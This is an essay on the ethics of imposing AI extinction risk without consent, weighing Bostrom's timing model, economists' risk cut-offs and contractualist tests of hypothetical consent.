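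The same tests apply to other activities that could kill enormous numbers of people. A country that keeps nuclear weapons ready to deter attack runs some risk of an accidental war. A laboratory that makes a virus more infectious to study it runs some risk of starting a pandemic. The table gives a rough assessment of each.

| Reason for allowing a risk without consent | Careful driving | Superintelligence | Nuclear deterrence | Risky virus research |
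|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability is negligible | mostly | only if the sceptics are right | doubtful | depends on the experiment |
| The harm would reach only a few people | yes | no | no | no |
| Those who impose the risk can control it | mostly | nobody has shown this | partly | partly |
| Those exposed impose a similar risk in return | drivers only | no | nuclear states only | no |
| People can opt out | at great cost | no | no | barely |
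| The people exposed gain overall | usually | disputed | disputed | disputed |

Nuclear deterrence is hard to justify under a consent requirement, mainly because it endangers people in countries outside the dispute. If two nuclear powers that threaten each other went to war, people in Malawi could starve even though they threaten neither. Decker suggests that only using nuclear weapons was immoral, not creating them. That doesn't answer the objection that people haven't consented to the risk of somebody using them.

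Most of these tests therefore count against all three activities. This does not discredit the tests as a ban on driving would, because many people already object to deterrence and to risky virus research. Defenders of those two activities usually argue that they prevent something worse, such as a conventional war between great powers or a natural pandemic. This argument appeals to Steigleder's condition of normative inevitability, which AI developers could also try to meet. *On extinction risk over time and AI* exempts AI from its ban if the AI convincingly lowers the total risk of extinction, for example by making nuclear war less likely.

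### Whether stopping AI needs consent too

Opponents of AI who appeal to consent face a difficulty: if every decision that affects someone's chance of dying needs that person's consent, it may be wrong to stop building AI as well as to build it. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many such deaths. A government that stopped the technology would therefore also be changing people's chances of dying without asking them all. A woman with terminal cancer, for example, might lose her chance of a cure because of a pause she had not consented to.

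The usual reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. D'Alessandro illustrates this with two cases. It seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but permissible to leave one person to drown while saving three. Similarly, a developer whose system kills everyone has caused those deaths, but a developer who stops work has not caused the woman's death from cancer.

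Decker would reject the contrast, because he regards extinction as a "shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". But every murder victim would also have died eventually, so his argument would excuse murder too. He also says that death doesn't matter to the dead, which would make it harder to explain why saving 170,000 people a day is so important.

A more serious problem is that a pause may not count as just failing to help. A developer that chooses to stop withholds its own help, but a government that bans AI prevents others from helping. Someone who blocks an ambulance can't excuse themselves by saying that the disease killed the patient. Nozick argues that people owe no compensation to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, and that neighbours owe none to a factory they stop from using a dangerous process. This addresses a developer's complaint about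 being stopped, but not the complaint of a patient who needed what the factory would have made.

Steigleder's speeding parent suggests an answer for the patient. Suppose the parent is driving out of control towards a crowded crossing and a police officer blocks the road. The injured child may die because of the delay, but the officer has done nothing wrong, since the child had no right to a rescue that endangered everyone on the crossing. A pause on AI looks similar if building it is an impermissible way to save people, but more like blocking an ambulance if building it is permissible. The difference between killing and letting die therefore can't settle the matter unless we first judge whether imposing the risk is permissible.

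That difference also has limits. D'Alessandro notes that many defenders of duties think the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for helping them, but not infinitely stronger. Suppose, generously, that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A one-year pause would then mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose also that going ahead immediately would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Someone who weighs killing and failing to save equally would go ahead, while someone who counts killing as twice as bad would compare 1% with 0.8% and wait. If going ahead added only 0.1 points, both would go ahead.

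### Which course is the default

When neither course has everyone's consent, people often fall back on the status quo. Here, that could mean either keeping the world without superintelligence, as it is now, or letting companies continue to develop it, as they are already doing. Each side can therefore describe the other as proposing a change.

Steigleder requires more justification for imposing a risk than for forbidding it, regardless of what is already happening, because the person imposing the risk can choose whether to act, while the people affected are simply exposed. Häggström similarly thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. This seems fair, since developers know most about their systems and can decline to build them. But a government also has power over the people it affects, and a patient waiting for a cure is exposed to its decisions.

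A government can at least lift a pause that turns out to be a mistake. D'Alessandro gives reversibility as a reason to put safety first when designing AI. That reason applies here too, but only to humanity as a whole, because people who die during the pause can't benefit when it is lifted.

The two courses also differ in what people can refuse. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that many religious and conservative people find the prospect of biological immortality repellent. They could refuse an anti-ageing treatment, just as a Jehovah's Witness can refuse a blood transfusion, but they could not refuse extinction. This gives some support to a default against building superintelligence, at least for anyone who takes consent seriously. It is much less comforting to the woman with cancer, because she can't refuse the pause either.

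## Hypothetical consent based on each person's interests

AI developers can't ask eight billion people for permission, but they might be able to show that anyone who understood the risk would accept it, much as a surgeon presumes that an unconscious patient would agree to an operation. In the simplest version of this test, a developer may impose a risk if a well-informed, self-interested person would accept it, meaning someone who knows the odds and cares only about the length and quality of their own life.

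These conditions replace the opinions of eight billion people with a calculation. They also leave out much that real people care about, such as what happens to their children.

### Surgery for a fatal illness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, made this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He rejects Russell's comparison with Russian roulette and compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery instead. A patient with advanced coronary disease may have only months to live. Her chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. A bypass operation could kill her immediately or give her many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in roughly her position, because ageing will kill them within decades and superintelligence might cure it.

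His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It uses five quantities:

- m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence.
- m₁ is the same chance after a successful launch.
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life now.
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.
- x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once.

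Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying can expect to live another 1/m years. Without superintelligence, their remaining life is therefore worth q₀/m₀ on average. With an immediate launch it is worth q₁/m₁ if they survive, which has a probability of 1 − x. Launching is better for them if

(1 − x) · q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (just over 30). He also assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the cut-off is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, so a 3% chance of success would be enough.

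The cut-off falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%, if superintelligence adds only 20 years. Whether everybody gets the treatment affects the cut-off less. A person with a one in ten chance of living another 1,400 years, who would otherwise live another 40, would live 176 more years on average, and so should still accept a risk of up to 77%. Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the promise of an enormously long life, and nobody knows whether superintelligence could deliver it.

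The model also treats death as the worst possible result. In an online discussion, one reader objected that a partly successful attempt to control AI could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. Someone who feared servitude more than death would want a lower cut-off.

### Impatience, caution and delay

Bostrom also considers discounting later years of life, at 3% a year in his middle case. This is mathematically equivalent to adding 3 percentage points to both death rates, and it lowers the highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97% to 44%.

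Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has plenty. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore values a life of X discounted years at X^0.74, a curve from health economics research. This lowers the cut-off further, from 44% to 35%, but the cut-off rises to 61% if life after the launch is twice as good.

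This curve may still overstate people's willingness to take risks. Someone who followed it would refuse the coin toss but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining life, which seems almost as reckless as accepting the toss. Researchers estimated the curve from choices about lives of ordinary length, and those choices may reveal little about how people would gamble to gain centuries of life.

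Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is mostly about when to launch. If launching today carries a 50% risk and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 5% each year, waiting another year makes the launch safer, but the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait without discounting is 8.8 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 32% and about a fifth of the people alive today have died of other causes. With 3% discounting, the best wait is 15.3 years and the remaining risk is 23%.

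Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because researchers soon finish the most valuable work, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. His advice, as far as he gives any, is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then perhaps pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

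He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or could become permanent. He considers only people alive now. In the online discussion he said that he would not endorse this perspective as the whole of ethics, but that it was worth working out as one part of a more complicated view.

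Leaving out future people matters a great deal. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality. Suppose an alchemist in 1500 had invented an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. People who thought only of themselves should have let him release it. If they had, almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born.

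### Wealth instead of longer life

AI might make people much richer without making them live much longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that would justify. He takes the standpoint of a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing, but the people in his model are all alike, so the planner's choice is close to the one each of them would make.

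In his first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone who consumes c, measured in years of their own consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 or so that they consume. AI is therefore worth starting if δ is 1%, since 6% is less than 10%, but not if it is 2%.

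How long the planner should keep using AI depends on how quickly life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how sharply the benefits of consumption diminish. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v(c) rises slowly. If δ is 1%, the planner should then use AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2 instead, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%.

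Jones then considers a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. AI raises growth to 10% and, in some versions, life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

| Utility | Faster growth only | Faster growth and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
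| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, money can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. For γ = 2, the wellbeing from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. This is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption grows, so no amount of money could make a year more than a sixth better. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the planner would accept a risk of only 7.1%. The limit doesn't apply to longer lives, which is why they raise the cut-offs so much.

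Jones doesn't claim to know the right value of γ. But logarithmic utility (γ = 1) implies that infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing, and many economists prefer values above 1. If γ is 2 or 3, wealth alone would not justify Hubinger's 10% risk, but a doubled lifespan would.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), gives a planner a similar choice and mostly finds much lower cut-offs. In one of their central cases, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone immediately. The planner would accept a risk of up to 45% with logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% if their equivalent of γ is 1.5, and about one in 87,000 if it is 2. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

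Growiec and Prettner's very low figures depend heavily on their choice to set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, and hardly anyone behaves as if that were true. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so his cut-offs are probably a better guide to what a self-interested person would accept.

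Growiec and Prettner also show how a planner's choice can differ from a person's. If γ is 1.5 and AI is certain to cause extinction eventually, their planner would still go ahead with AI if extinction were at least 196 years away. A self-interested person with 40 years left to live might accept a much earlier extinction, such as one in 100 years.

### People who would refuse

These models use an average person, but real people have very different amounts to lose. The table applies Bostrom's first formula to three people, assuming no discounting and no change in quality of life.

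| Person | Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with terminal cancer | 0.5 | 99.96% | 98% |
| Average person | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| Healthy newborn | 80 | 94% | 20% |

If superintelligence added 20 years and carried a 25% risk, the woman and the average person should accept the gamble, but the newborn should refuse it. The risk a person should accept also depends on wealth. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 4% for each year of using AI, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

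Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts and says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because an old woman might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while young people might want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

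That may be a reasonable way to choose a policy, but it isn't consent. Superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk together, so if the test requires each person's hypothetical consent, the risk can be no higher than the most reluctant person would accept. Someone who is content with life as it is and doesn't want to live beyond a normal lifespan might not accept any risk.

Bostrom argues that such people may be mistaken about their interests. He thinks seventy years might seem enough when old age brings pain and loneliness, but not if people could stay young and keep their friends. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives. But the same study found that the people who made decisions for the patients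 consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. If even they misjudged the patients' preferences, it is hard to be confident about what billions of strangers would accept.

### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in footnote 21 that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A reader in the online discussion applied this to a case in which someone could give 3% of people, chosen at random, 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97%. Each person would have the same chances as in Bostrom's gamble, so his first formula gives the same result for both cases. But the reader's case involves deliberately killing about 7.8 billion people to benefit 240 million, which almost everyone would find horrifying.

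The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the 240 million survivors could have children. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that having children can partly or fully offset the risk of individual deaths, but not the risk of extinction. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, but accepts that many people would disagree and might want lower cut-offs.

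Bostrom replied that his first model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models add some of what the first leaves out. His reply is fair, but the reader pointed out that the objection also applies to the later models. In the example with an 8.8-year wait, the remaining 32% risk corresponds to killing about 2.5 billion people.

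Bostrom also suggested that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. This distinction could help defend a government that merely permits AI, but it is less help to a developer whose own system would do the killing. He further suggested that the lottery would treat people equally beforehand but very unequally afterwards, which some egalitarians would object to. It would be strange to prefer extinction for avoiding this inequality, since it does so by killing the lucky 3% as well.

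I think the objection succeeds against the test, whether or not it applies to Bostrom's own views. People who cared only about their own chances would accept the lottery as readily as the gamble. If the lottery is still wrong, then imposing a gamble isn't justified just because it serves each person's interests beforehand.

### Whether hypothetical consent counts as consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he sees as a sign of elitism. He doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy. A defender of the calculation could say that these people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism,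 which he doesn't always oppose, but he does oppose it when it could kill everyone. He would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answered a similar criticism in the online discussion. He said that the patient in his analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the risks and benefits can help her make it. People can do the same for AI without first settling who ought to decide. This is a good defence of the paper, since voters would need such calculations too. But it makes the calculation advice to the patient, and a surgeon still needs her consent even when the advice is good.

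The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the general objection in the 1970s while discussing John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a man owns a painting and doesn't know its value. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday if anyone had offered, but on Tuesday he learns that it is a masterpiece. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

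AI developers could reply that their test imagines a well-informed person, unlike the owner on Monday. But even if the owner had known everything and would gladly have sold the painting for a million dollars, a buyer couldn't take it and leave the money, because the owner's right to decide includes the right to turn down a good offer.

Hypothetical agreement can still help show that a rule is fair. Dworkin also imagined two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing from the deck. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. We can reasonably tell the second player that he would have agreed to abandon such hands if asked before the game. This shows him that the rule is fair and that he objects only because of the cards he holds, though it doesn't bind him as a promise would. To make the same argument about AI, a developer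 would have to show that the gamble is fair to the people who would lose by it, including the newborn, and a calculation of the average person's life expectancy can't show that.

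## Hypothetical consent based on principles nobody could reasonably reject

Contract theories of morality use hypothetical agreement as Dworkin's poker player does, to show that a rule is fair. In these theories, the principles people could agree to under fair conditions are a guide to what they owe each other. A survey of how people would actually choose wouldn't identify those principles.

The theories differ on what makes the conditions fair. In some, people don't know who they are, so that nobody can favour themselves. In others, people know exactly who they are but may raise only certain objections.

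### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging a social arrangement by imagining an equal chance of being anyone in it. A self-interested person in that position would choose the arrangement with the highest average wellbeing, because that average is her own expected wellbeing. In Rawls's version, which he called the veil of ignorance, people don't know even the odds of ending up in any particular position. Rawls thought they would therefore choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. He meant this for choosing the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to AI goes beyond what he claimed.

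A veil usually makes people more careful about harming others. A factory owner who might turn out to be one of the neighbours will worry more about smoke. But the owner of the storage tank would die in the explosion too, so he has the same one in 10,000 chance of dying whoever he turns out to be. Human extinction is also a danger that people share equally, so hiding their identities can't make them more careful about it, though it does hide how much each of them has to lose.

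Suppose AI would add 20 years to the lives of the woman with terminal cancer, the average person and the newborn, who have half a year, 40 years and 80 years left. Someone behind Harsanyi's veil, with an equal chance of being any of the three, can expect about 40 years without AI and so should accept a risk of up to 33%. This is the same limit that self-interest sets for Bostrom's average person, but it exposes the newborn to more than the 20% risk they would accept for themselves. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject this use of the veil because it ignores the separateness of persons. A bad year can be worth enduring for better years later in the same life, but the newborn gets nothing from the extra years that go to the woman.

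Rawls's maximin rule is much more cautious, but its case against AI is weaker than it first seems. The worst outcome with AI is dying in the catastrophe. The worst outcome without it is dying young of something AI might have cured, which is nearly as bad for the person who dies. Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed maximin in daily life could never cross a street. Rawls recommended it only when the odds are unreliable, some outcomes are intolerable and people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. AI meets the first two conditions, but the third fails for the woman with cancer, who cares a great deal about the gains.

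The result also depends on who is behind the veil. Suppose that ten people will be born for each person alive today if humanity survives, and that each will live 80 years without AI or 100 with it. Suppose also that the person choosing might be any of them and counts never being born as zero years of life. The table shows the highest extinction risk she should accept from launching AI now.

| Who is behind the veil | If the alternative is never launching | If the alternative is a safe launch, too late for anyone alive today |
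|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 33% | 33% |
| People alive today and future people | 21% | 1.9% |

Counting future people makes only a moderate difference when the choice is now or never, because they would benefit from AI too, but an enormous difference when waiting is possible, because they have nothing to gain from haste. The parties in Rawls's original position all belong to one generation but don't know which. He thought a meeting of everyone who might ever live would stretch the imagination too far.

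### Scanlon's test

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. This test doesn't use a veil of ignorance. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* explains two limits on reasonable rejection. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, and they can't combine their objections. They must also compare their burden with the burdens other principles would place on others.

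Scanlon's best-known example is a technician trapped against live equipment in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him from the painful shocks requires interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the rescuers should cut the signal however many people are watching.

Contractualism gives the newborn's complaint more weight than Harsanyi's veil does, because small gains to other people can't be added together to outweigh it. But the rule against combining complaints also applies to deaths. If AI kills everyone, contractualism counts eight billion complaints, each about the loss of one life, and no further complaint about the total.

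### Complaints before and after the outcome

Comparing complaints is straightforward when everyone knows who will suffer. When they don't, contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints by people's prospects (ex ante) or by what eventually happens to them (ex post).

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante reading, which discounts each person's complaint by their chance of being harmed. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second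 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose the second vaccine for that child. Frick therefore recommends it for all of them, although about 1,000 will probably die.

On the ex post reading, the complaint of whoever ends up harmed is the one that matters, even if nobody yet knows who that will be. The second vaccine is almost certain to kill at least one child, and that child's complaint is stronger than any child's complaint about a paralysed leg, so the doctors should use the first vaccine. Scanlon originally took this view, but Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his mind and gave Frick some of the credit.

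Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue for looking at outcomes, using a case in which two boys, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind and a stranger, Teresa, can give them one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with a considerable impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get full sight. The second medicine is worth 0.825 to each boy on average, so it offers both better prospects.

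However, Teresa thinks that helping the worse-off boy matters more than a slightly higher total. If she knew which boy would be the unlucky one, she would choose the first medicine for his sake. She can therefore be sure that she would choose it if she had full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

Rüger gives a harsher example against Frick. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot and kill the person in the weak box or shoot at the other 25, leaving each with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, any contractualist would spare that person. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one in 26 chance of being in the weak one. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the person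 in the weak box is killed and 9.52 if that person is spared. Frick's view therefore favours the killing. It seems strange that making the boxes opaque could make this acceptable.

### One certain death or a tiny chance of killing everyone

Suppose an epidemic strikes a country of a million people. One treatment would stop it without killing anyone, but one identifiable man would lose a leg. The government has two alternatives that would spare his leg. The first is a vaccine that is certain to kill exactly one person, chosen at random. The second is a gas that has a one in a million chance of killing everyone in the country and is otherwise harmless. Each alternative gives every person a one in a million chance of dying and causes one death on average.

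Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses similar cases involving 40 million Californians. In one that falls between these two, each person faces an independent risk, so there might be no deaths or several. The table applies both readings to all three cases, treating the loss of a leg as 2 points on Rüger's ten-point scale.

| Alternative | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths | Ex ante reading | Ex post reading |
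|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine that kills exactly one person | 100% | 1 | allowed | forbidden |
| Independent one in a million risk for each person | 63% | 1 | allowed | forbidden |
| Gas with a one in a million chance of killing everyone | 0.0001% | 1 | allowed | allowed |

On the ex ante reading, nobody has a complaint worth more than 0.00001 points against any of the alternatives, so the man keeps his leg. On the ex post reading, the vaccine's victim has a complaint worth 10 points, which easily outweighs the man's, so the two readings give different verdicts on the vaccine.

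They agree about the gas because no victim would fare worse than everyone else. The ex post reading protects people like Bill, who loses while someone else gains. With the gas, everyone shares the same fate, so even the person who turns out worst off has only a one in a million chance of dying, and their complaint is as small as everyone else's. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument has no implications when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Teresa would release the gas if she knew it was harmless but not if she knew it would kill everyone, so she can't infer now what she would do with full information.

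Contractualism therefore seems to allow a government to risk a million people's lives to save one man's leg. The ex post reading allows this but forbids a vaccine that would kill only one of the million. Steuwer counts this against the ex post reading, whose supporters often want to treat risks alike when the expected number of deaths is the same. They could do this by adding up everyone's complaints about the gas, but then it is hard to explain why they don't also add up the football fans' complaints.

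Zameska (2025) argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that contractualists should give up equal treatment. Contractualism is about what people can justify to actual individuals, so a complaint that somebody will certainly have takes priority over one that nobody may have. The vaccine is certain to harm someone, whereas the gas probably won't harm anyone. This explains why the verdicts differ, but it doesn't make the verdict about the gas easier to accept, because a million people would die if things went wrong.

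Another possible reply is that a risk of death, however small, is a more serious kind of complaint than missing some football, so people may add up the risks but not the annoyance. Steuwer answers with a case where rescuers can save only one of two people, and one of the two needs an ambulance that would slightly endanger other road users. If tiny risks of death always mattered, rescuers would have to save the other person for that reason alone, which seems wrong.

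Frick accepts that we sometimes need to consider more than individual complaints. One of his examples compares rescuing a trapped miner with spending the same money on safety for 100 future miners, which would cut each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. He would rescue the trapped miner, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. But with 1,000 future miners, it would save 20 on average, and he thinks the total loss of life should then count as well. Rüger objects that if we turn to other principles whenever contractualism gives the wrong answer, contractualism itself contributes little. The objection is fair, but without some added principle, contractualism can't take the scale of an extinction into account.

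### Applying the test to AI

The estimates that worry AI researchers are much higher than one in a million. On the same scale, a 10% chance of death is worth 1 point, half as much as losing a leg. Steuwer allows people to add up complaints if each is strong enough to be relevant to the opposing one, so billions of complaints of this size could easily outweigh the man's. His lenient verdict on the gas therefore offers little support to a developer who believes Hubinger's figure.

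The same point limits an argument by Rethink Priorities, which concludes that contractualists should donate to malaria prevention instead of trying to reduce extinction risks. The argument is about whom to help, and it compares mosquito nets with a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction, which does very little for any one person. People exposed to a 10% risk of death have a much stronger claim, and their claim is against whoever is creating the risk.

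However, a ban on AI would also give some people strong complaints. Suppose again that AI would add 20 years to every life if it went well and kill everyone if it didn't. On the ex ante reading, with x as the probability of extinction, the complaints measured in expected years of life are

newborn's complaint against launching = 80 − 100(1 − x)

woman's complaint against a ban = 20.5(1 − x) − 0.5

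At a 25% risk of extinction, the newborn loses 5 years of life on average if the AI is launched, while the woman with cancer loses about 15 if it is banned. The woman's complaint is stronger, so the test would allow the launch. The two complaints become equal at a risk of about 33%, or 27% if killing someone is twice as bad as failing to save them. The ex post reading doesn't help the newborn, because the outcome that kills her also kills everyone else.

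Many people would expect contractualism to protect the newborn, and whether it does depends mainly on how likely AI is to save the woman. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of producing her cure in time, a ban would shorten her life by only 1.4 years on average, and the newborn would have the stronger complaint. Developers who cite patients like her as a reason to launch therefore need evidence that their systems would cure people who are already ill, as well as evidence about the risk.

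Like the self-interested test, the ex ante reading fails to distinguish a 97% chance of extinction from the lottery that kills 97% of people. The ex post reading at least gives grounds to condemn the lottery on behalf of those certain to die.

### People who are never born

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because only those give anybody a personal complaint.

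On this reasoning, someone who would be born in 2300 if humanity survived has no complaint about never being born. If a developer causes extinction before then, she never exists, so there is nobody to whom the developer owes a justification. If humanity survives and she is born, she hasn't suffered the loss. The people killed in an extinction do have complaints, even though nobody survives to voice them, because Scanlon's test is whether an act is justifiable to people, which doesn't depend on anyone being left to hear the justification.

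Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing. But even if they can be, contractualism may give their complaints little weight. Rethink Priorities point out that any particular future person has only a tiny chance of being born, so each person's claim is tiny too, and contractualism doesn't allow these claims to be added together. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion on both readings of risk. In a later chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with the view that people should give most of their attention to the very far future.

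People who will actually be born are in a different position, because a child born two years from now and killed by AI two years later would have as strong a complaint as anyone alive today. People born into a world that AI had damaged but not destroyed might too. But if they would never have existed without a policy, it may not have made them worse off, so it is harder to say how it wrongs them. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that contractualism can still explain how risky policies wrong people in the further future. One awkward consequence is that a catastrophe would wrong the miserable descendants of a few survivors, but if it killed everybody there would be no descendants for it to wrong.

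Whether an act wrongs anyone is a separate question from how bad its results are. Torres classes Scanlon's contractualism as an equivalence view about right and wrong, on which the way people die out can be wrong but the absence of people afterwards cannot. Torres focuses on what makes extinction bad, and holds an equivalence view there too. On such a view, killing everyone is still the worst possible catastrophe, because it kills the most people. Torres adds that it might cause a special kind of despair, since nobody could take comfort in others carrying on. This resembles Finneron-Burns's fourth reason, though it would not apply if extinction came without warning.

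Other philosophers think the loss of future generations matters far more. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between killing nobody and killing 99%. On a contractualist view, killing everyone rather than 99% adds only about 80 million victims. Someone who agrees with Parfit could still use Scanlon's test to decide what a developer owes to each person, but would need another reason to object to the loss of all future generations.

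## The Kaldor-Hicks compensation test

Contractualists weigh one person's burden against another's, such as the trapped technician's shocks against a football fan's annoyance. By the 1930s many economists doubted that anyone could make such comparisons scientifically. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened the task to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers working on different principles. An economist could replace them with a scale of his own, but Hicks thought that was a job for "the prophet and the social reformer". He could also average the readings, but then he would have to decide how much weight to give each person, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones.

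An economist who refuses to weigh one person's gains against another's losses can still approve a Pareto improvement, because nobody loses from it. But Hicks pointed out that ordinary economic reforms change prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other. Economists who could recommend only reforms that harmed nobody could therefore recommend almost none.

### What Kaldor and Hicks proposed

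The test came out of an argument about the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain, which Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal hurt landlords and helped people who bought bread. According to *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain could exceed the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for that assumption.

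Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they didn't need it. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes him as saying it was "quite sufficient" to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who lost. Whether the landlords should actually receive the money was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

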